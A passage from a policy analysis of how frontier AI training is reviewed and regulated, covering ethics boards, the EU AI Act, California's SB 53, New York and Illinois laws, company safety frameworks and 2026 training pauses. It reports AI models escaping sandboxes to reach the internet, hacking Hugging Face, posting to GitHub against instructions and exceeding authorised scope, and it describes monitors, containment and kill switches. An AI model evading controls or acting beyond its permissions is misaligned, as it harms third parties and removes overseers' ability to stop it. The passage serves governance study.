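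Authors behave differently when acceptance still depends on how they respond to ethical concerns. All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted on ethical grounds in 2021 eventually appeared at the conference. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that the concerns are not lost after a rejection. They also suggest an ethics review early in a project, which authors would have to complete before submitting the full paper.

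Neither change would have much effect on frontier models, because a conference can review only the papers it receives, and a developer that keeps its training methods secret won't submit a paper about them.

### Ethics boards at companies

A company decides what its staff work on, so it can review a project before it begins. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up an Institutional Review Committee in 2019, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). Microsoft's programme, which considers effects on communities as well as on individuals, inspired the founders of Stanford's programme. Outsiders know little about how often either company's reviewers have refused a project.

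Google's best-known attempt to get outside advice was an eight-member council, announced in March 2019, to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council in early April, just over a week after announcing it and before it had met. The council would have had only an advisory role, and Google had chosen its members without first winning its employees' support.

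The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, achieved more. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

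The resignations and accompanying public criticism probably did more than the vote to stop the drones. But members can resign in protest only once, and Axon's earlier restraint on facial recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with the technology.

Microsoft made review part of its ordinary business by requiring employees to report "sensitive uses" of its AI, including those that could injure people, restrict their rights or affect their legal position. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft expected the system to misidentify women and minorities too often, because its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. The refusal lost Microsoft a sale, but it concerned only one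 customer's use of a finished product, and the company could still sell the same technology to others.

### Which features went with changes in the work?

The Stanford and ICLR results suggest that early review works better, but their figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford's 58% is the share of researchers who felt that review had influenced them, while ICLR's 17% is the share of papers in which outsiders could find a relevant change. If someone had compared the Stanford projects before and after review in the same way, the figure might have been much lower than 58%. The case of the Stanford researcher who had already collected the data is better evidence about timing, because the panel and its control over funding were the same as for the other projects, but the review came too late to help.

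Reviewers' power to enforce their advice seems to matter at least as much. Authors met NeurIPS's conditions when acceptance depended on them, but ICLR authors dropped their promises once the reviewers had lost their influence. Stanford's panel never had to recommend against a project in its first year, perhaps because researchers knew the panel could delay their funding. Axon's managers were free to announce the drones, and the researchers in Zurich were free to ignore their university committee's advice.

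The importance of expertise is harder to judge, because nobody has tested the same review with different experts. Some ICLR authors dismissed criticism that they thought came from a misunderstanding of their field. Stanford's experience with the chemistry tool suggests that even well-informed reviewers may have no remedy.

No public record shows any of these reviews deciding whether a frontier training run could go ahead. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting internal resources, such as permission to hire staff. For a frontier developer, the obvious resource is computing time. A research team would have to answer the reviewers' questions before it received the chips for a large run.

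But Stanford's arrangement works partly because HAI loses very little by delaying a grant. The leaders of an AI company would control both the chips and the review board, and they might lose months of revenue if the board said no. Researchers turned down by Stanford's panel could also look for money elsewhere, as with the European Union's grants. A company's staff would have to change jobs to find an alternative, and if the law required the review, the whole company would have no alternative.

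## What do the laws in force require before release?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model, or to submit the project to an ethics committee as China's rules do. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on self-assessment and disclosure. They differ most in how they treat a model that is never released to the public.

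A hypothetical case shows the differences between these laws. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion has its headquarters in San Francisco and researchers in New York and Dublin. In January 2027 it begins training a model large enough to exceed the computing threshold in all these laws. Training ends in April. From May to September, researchers in all three offices use the model to write and test the training code for its successor. The company then retires the model without having sold access to it. Five months of internal use is plausible, since OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer.

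### The EU's two exclusions for research

The AI Act excludes research in two places. Article 2(6) excludes any system or model built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", however long the research lasts. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model, including work by commercial developers, until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

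The rest of Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to obey other EU law during the research and does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests an unfinished agent on real customers therefore cannot claim the research exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if an agent breaks out of its sandbox and reaches another company's servers, because the conditions are real but the developer did not intend to test anything there.

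The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states more simply that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". A developer that relied on this sentence alone could break the law, because some duties on the largest general-purpose models already apply during training.

### EU duties during training

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

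The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power months ahead, so they usually know before the run begins. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore expect providers to estimate the total computing power before a large pretraining run. The guidelines also treat that run as the start of the model's lifecycle.

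The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives developers one way to meet these duties, is more explicit. Its signatories promise to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if they find those risks acceptable. In principle, a model could fail this test halfway through training, but the developer itself judges whether it passes. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and largely decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

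These duties seem to contradict Article 2(8), which excludes development before release, but the two can be reconciled. A developer that places a model on the market must have managed its risks beforehand, including during training. If nobody places the model on the market or puts it into service, Article 2(8) may exempt the whole project. A developer's duties during training can therefore depend on what it later does with the model, and developers sometimes change their plans.

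### Does the AI Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments on both sides. The best argument for coverage has four steps:

1. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use".
2. An AI system is more than a model. It also includes the software, tools and permissions that let the model do something. Researchers who want a model to write training code have to build such a system around it.
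3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a provider who builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply from that point, even if the company never sells anything.

The Commission's guidelines offer some support for applying the Act to internal use of general-purpose models, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". The Act's purpose arguably supports this reading too, since otherwise a company might have duties for a modest specialised system that its staff used, but none for its most capable model.

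A broader but less convincing argument for coverage is that a company places a model on the market by letting its own staff use it. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and under other EU product rules, commercial activity includes use in a company's own business. But this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "market", and it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

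Opponents of coverage can cite Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models refers only to placing them on the market. They can also cite Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

Recital 97 also contains perhaps the most awkward passage for supporters of coverage. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not "essential" to what it offers customers and people's rights are not affected. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. This limit weakens the passage, but it also weakens the case for coverage, because the third step above depends on the same recital.

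In the imagined case, the dispute would probably be over the word "essential". The company could say that it sells its current chatbot without the internal model. The Commission could reply that the company's business is selling a series of models, and that the internal model wrote the training code for the next one. This argument seems stronger if the company later releases the successor. It is harder to make in May, when the successor does not exist and the company can still say it is only experimenting.

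The exclusion for scientific research is unlikely to help the company. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* draws on definitions in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, and finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented.

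The analogy has limits. A project can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider and still be scientific, and a discovery about how models learn may improve a commercial product two years later. But the imagined company would struggle to show that science was its model's sole purpose, because it trained a general-purpose model and used it to build a commercial successor.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where the system and its output are used. It can apply here because the researchers in Dublin use the system in the EU. If the company kept the model in California but sent its results to Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, since it covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A company with no European staff could keep both the model and its output out of the EU.

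The Act probably covers the model from May, when the company starts using it, and possibly from January. Kwon and Casper also lean towards coverage but describe the Act's key boundaries as untested.

### What the Commission could do about it

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imagined company, 3% would be $300 million.

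These powers are much less useful if the Commission doesn't know that the model exists. Under the Code of Practice, signatories send a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market, which must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models. Kwon and Casper expect that for a purely internal model, the Commission would mostly see the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures rather than the abilities of any particular model. If the argument from Recital 97 is right, developers should also have to send a Model Report when they build the model into an internal system, but few would volunteer that interpretation.

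Under the Code, signatories should also report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, even if they never release the model. Such a report could have alerted the Commission to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but only after the damage was done.

### California's SB 53

California's law is much clearer about internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has "initiated the training" of a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

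A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- secures "unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight;
- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

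The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these, but it penalises a company for breaking its own promises. If the imagined company committed in its framework to halt training when a model reached a certain level of hacking ability, but kept training, the state could sue.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break, and easier for a court to enforce, than a statement that the company takes appropriate measures. A company can also change its framework, including any condition it promised to meet before training, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

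Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office, and are exempt from the state's public records law. Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what information about internal deployment the developer should disclose. A summary could leave out, for example, how long the model works without human direction or how many of its changes to the training code a person reviews.

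The more detailed transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. The imagined company could therefore invite outside testers without having to publish anything about the model.

### Which incidents California wants to hear about

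A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
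- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

So if a foreign government stole the imagined company's model and nobody had yet been harmed, this law would not require the company to report the theft. That is strange, because the same law requires the company to explain how it protects unreleased weights.

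The definition also explains why Mackenzie Arnold thought the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have been reportable. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the intrusion could only have qualified as deception. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but a prosecutor would have to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The statute also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, but that exception would probably not have applied because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking.

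Employees may notice problems that never reach the threshold for a report. The law protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who only writes training code may not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

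The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company that spent $500 million on a training run, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the run's cost. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law has no such requirement, so the state must largely trust developers' summaries.

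### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Kwon and Casper compared the two in January 2026, before New York finalised its text, and found nearly identical requirements for a published framework, risk assessments before extensive internal use, and quarterly summaries. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours, but has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protections.

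An agency cannot enforce a law against a developer it has not identified. New York addresses this problem by requiring developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, while California leaves it unsolved. New York's Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. In the imagined case, the company's New York office should be enough for the Act to apply.

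Illinois has gone further in checking what companies say, because its SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, which improves on unverified summaries. But if the auditor can only compare the company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework could still pass.

### What the imagined company would owe

| Law | What the company owes | To whom | When |
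|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if it covers the model | Notice that the model will exceed the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing, so around the start of training if the duties reach back that far |
| EU AI Act, if it covers the model | Testing, risk reduction and security; reports of serious incidents | European Commission, which can demand evidence | During internal use, and arguably from the start of training |
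| EU AI Act, if it does not | Nothing for this model | Nobody | Never |
| California SB 53 | A framework that covers internal use and the security of weights | The public | From the start of training, with a review at least once a year |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default, so once or twice between May and September |
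| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration | Department of Financial Services | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, then every two years |
| New York RAISE Act | A framework, summaries and incident reports | The public for the framework, the state for the rest | Much as in California, but within 72 hours for most incidents |
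| Illinois SB 315 | An audit | An auditor | From 2028, after the company has retired the model |

The company would not have to wait for a reply to any of these documents. In January, authorities in Brussels might receive a notice, and those in New York a registration that would not identify the model. California might not receive a summary mentioning the model's internal use until late July, almost three months after researchers began relying on it. The public could read the framework but might never learn that the model existed.

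Timing matters more for this model than for a chatbot. If the model put a hidden flaw into its successor's training code in the first week of May, a summary in July would be too late to prevent the flaw and would probably omit it. The state laws could still help afterwards if an investigator found that the company had promised to review such code but had not.

### Two earlier attempts to reach training

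The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that began before training. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production. It required AI developers to tell the government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the training and the model weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into quarterly reports that would have covered training planned for the following six months.

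President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised its rule. Under the proposal, the imagined company would have had to disclose its January training run in 2026. The government would have known which company was responsible for the run, but would have had no power under the rule to stop it.

California's SB 1047, which Goodwin describes as a stricter version of SB 53, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut everything down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for dangerous abilities.

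A second requirement would have applied after training. A developer could not have used the model for anything beyond training and evaluating it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The imagined company would have had to judge that risk itself before its researchers started work in May. It would not have needed the state's permission, but the attorney general could have challenged its judgement in court.

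Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a working group to develop a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

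Newsom reasonably objected to selecting models by size, but that objection did not apply to the precautions themselves. A company can secure its weights and prepare a shutdown without knowing how dangerous the model will turn out to be. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the requirement to take those precautions before training.

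## What do AI companies require of themselves before and during training?

California and New York require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the protection these laws offer depends largely on what the companies write in them. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal checks that applied to training, and both had stopped work for safety reasons. Each company decides for itself whether it has passed its checks, and it can rewrite them.

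### Promises made to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks throughout the lifecycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training", and to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below set thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were doing this. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) explains that the companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

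The words "as appropriate" let each company decide how much to assess before training. In its progress report for the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described its Preparedness Framework as a guide to "the safe deployment of our most advanced AI models". This suggests that the company was still thinking mainly about release.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when signing agreements with outside evaluators seven weeks later.

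### OpenAI's three stages

The scheme OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 includes safety reviews before internal use and before release. It uses different protections in research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It uses sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this containment so that engineers can find the gaps first.

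Once OpenAI employees use the model for practical work and give it wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. IT之家 reported that monitors look for attempts to bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

The review before internal deployment is the hardest to get right because engineers can test a network barrier directly but have to infer alignment from a model's behaviour in a limited number of situations. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every environment and has to use proxies. It also checks how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out.

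OpenAI is vague about who decides. It writes that its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders that recommends safeguards, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group's chair in 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The board committee is more independent of management and can delay a release until the company meets its safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported, but training and internal use have already happened by then.

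### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's most demanding rules concern reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

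The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
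4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The individual veto is strong in principle because a single doubtful reviewer can stop a run. But every reviewer works for OpenAI and would share the downsides of a delay. The company tries to counter this by holding each run's leader responsible for its safety case and by including safety in performance reviews. It also wants the Safety and Security Committee to see the safety cases and auditors to have enough access to check them.

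The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A pretraining run or an internal deployment would therefore need other rules. The guidelines also address safety rather than ethics.

### The run that did not stop

When one of its models reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI already had a rule for stopping dangerous runs. In August, it had said staff should pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach was false, according to Help Net Security.

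The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would not have helped, at least as 卜 describes it, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

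OpenAI's remedy was Control Room, a central system it announced on 9 November. Each time a research job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the job can get no more output, whatever its own code does. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that every research job involving an agent must have an approved safety case.

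OpenAI's Control Room is much closer to a real gate than a policy document is, because the researchers' own code cannot override it. A monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop, and in September that decision caused most of the delay. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

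It is also odd that safety cases went from an aspiration in September to a requirement for every agent job in November. OpenAI may have worked quickly, or it may now use the term for something less rigorous. Outsiders would have to read some of the cases to know which.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include an unusually clear promise about training. The policy tied safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels, and the company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

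Under its revised safety pledge, Anthropic will not stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

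This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does little good if an equally dangerous model is already on sale elsewhere. It is weaker for risks inside the company, because a competitor's release does not make Anthropic's own sandbox safer or its weights harder to steal.

Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, defended the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. But he credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly.

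The new policy relies on three things:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals for security, alignment and other safeguards;
- Risk Reports every three to six months, with some outside review;
- approval of major advances in capability by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

thezvi calls this a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. The roadmap does at least leave a public record. In February the company set itself the goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as well as its paid outside testers could. It gave itself until January 2027 and announced that it had finished in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outsiders can compare the goal with the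 claimed result, although Anthropic did the testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It argues through a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also describes a review process before internal deployment, and monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic says it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if dangerous tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

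### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one, a corporate body has to approve a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a list of possible bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The list begins with "such as" and joins the last two with "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell who would decide in a given case. The rule applies once a test finds the ability, which may be well after training has begun.

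Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks too. METR found that company frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, but that each company takes its own approach. Neither Meta nor xAI has published anything as detailed as OpenAI's rules for individual training runs. thezvi suspects that these two companies could easily game even a law requiring risk reports if they wanted to.

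### The pauses of 2026

The companies did stop work several times in 2026. In every case below, the company made the decision itself.

| When | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its ability to find software flaws | About four months |
| Disclosed in July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods | The model posted to GitHub against instructions | Until OpenAI had built new safeguards |
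| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests | No release date announced |
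| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Work on security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Safeguards against misuse needed improvement | Open-ended |

*Path to Astra* gives the date on which OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests. Holding back one model did not stop the series for long, since OpenAI had published system cards for a later version, GPT-6.2, by December.

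Some of these decisions were probably expensive. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI kept many jobs paused in August until it had moved them to more secure systems, and its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said they would stay paused for as long as that took. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the damage to safety research. Its expanded monitoring also increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

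Most of OpenAI's pauses came after a model had already escaped or disobeyed instructions, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop a run because of a flaw in a written safety case. Its decision to hold back its largest run is a closer example, but that also followed the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's November decision was more clearly preventive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the pause in general releases.

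Nothing in the February policy obviously required Anthropic to delay training on its own, and Kaplan's argument weighed against doing so. The company therefore did more in November than it had promised in February. That is encouraging, but it also means that the written policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, and that the company could later do only the minimum the policy requires.

Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Unlike the old pledge, this statement sets no capability level or test result that would force the company to stop. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

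### Other promises that changed

OpenAI has changed its promises too. In 2024 it said it would not release a model above the "Medium" risk level until safeguards had brought the score back to that level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule with a looser one for "High" models, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules may often lead to the same decision, but the newer one leaves more to the company's judgement. The update also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to other policies such as limits on political campaigning.

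In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, this time to add stricter controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Frequent revisions are reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and a company that never revised its rules would be more worrying. But frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to any particular version.

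Altman pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements provide less.

Companies also write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. California may be unable to penalise the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The wording can also differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which is much weaker than requiring a safety case before a run continues.

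### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, so a delayed release is easy to confirm, even if the reason for it is not. Outsiders can see almost nothing of a delay in training; Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin in January.

Anthropic has been under independent pressure to describe the delay accurately in only one place, the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. In it, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches believes that the delay happened. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. The shares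 rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

Belfield had suggested that companies make such claims checkable by sharing the expected start and end dates of a frontier run before it begins, either publicly or with their government. An official who had received Anthropic's November date could at least have compared it with the new one. Companies may consider these dates commercially sensitive, which is a reason to share them with the government in confidence.

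There is a little more evidence about OpenAI's pauses. Hugging Face confirmed the July attack from its own records, and outside investigators visited OpenAI. For the September pause, the public mainly has OpenAI's own account of when training stopped and restarted. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that its run failed to stop on time, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known.

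In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The statement said the September pause had carried "a real competitive cost". A developer has less reason to pause for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are pausing too.

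## What would a developer have to show before a training run goes ahead?

A developer would have to show that the run is unlikely to do serious harm with the planned safeguards in place, and say in advance what would make it stop the run. It would set this out in a safety case, as OpenAI now requires for its own research jobs involving agents. Nuclear power operators need similar documents to build and run a plant, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

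*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development decisions, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model does not exist yet and will keep changing until the run ends.

Suppose a developer wants to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing software. The model will attempt 10 million programming tasks, or episodes, with many copies working at once in sandboxes.

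### The top claim and the setting

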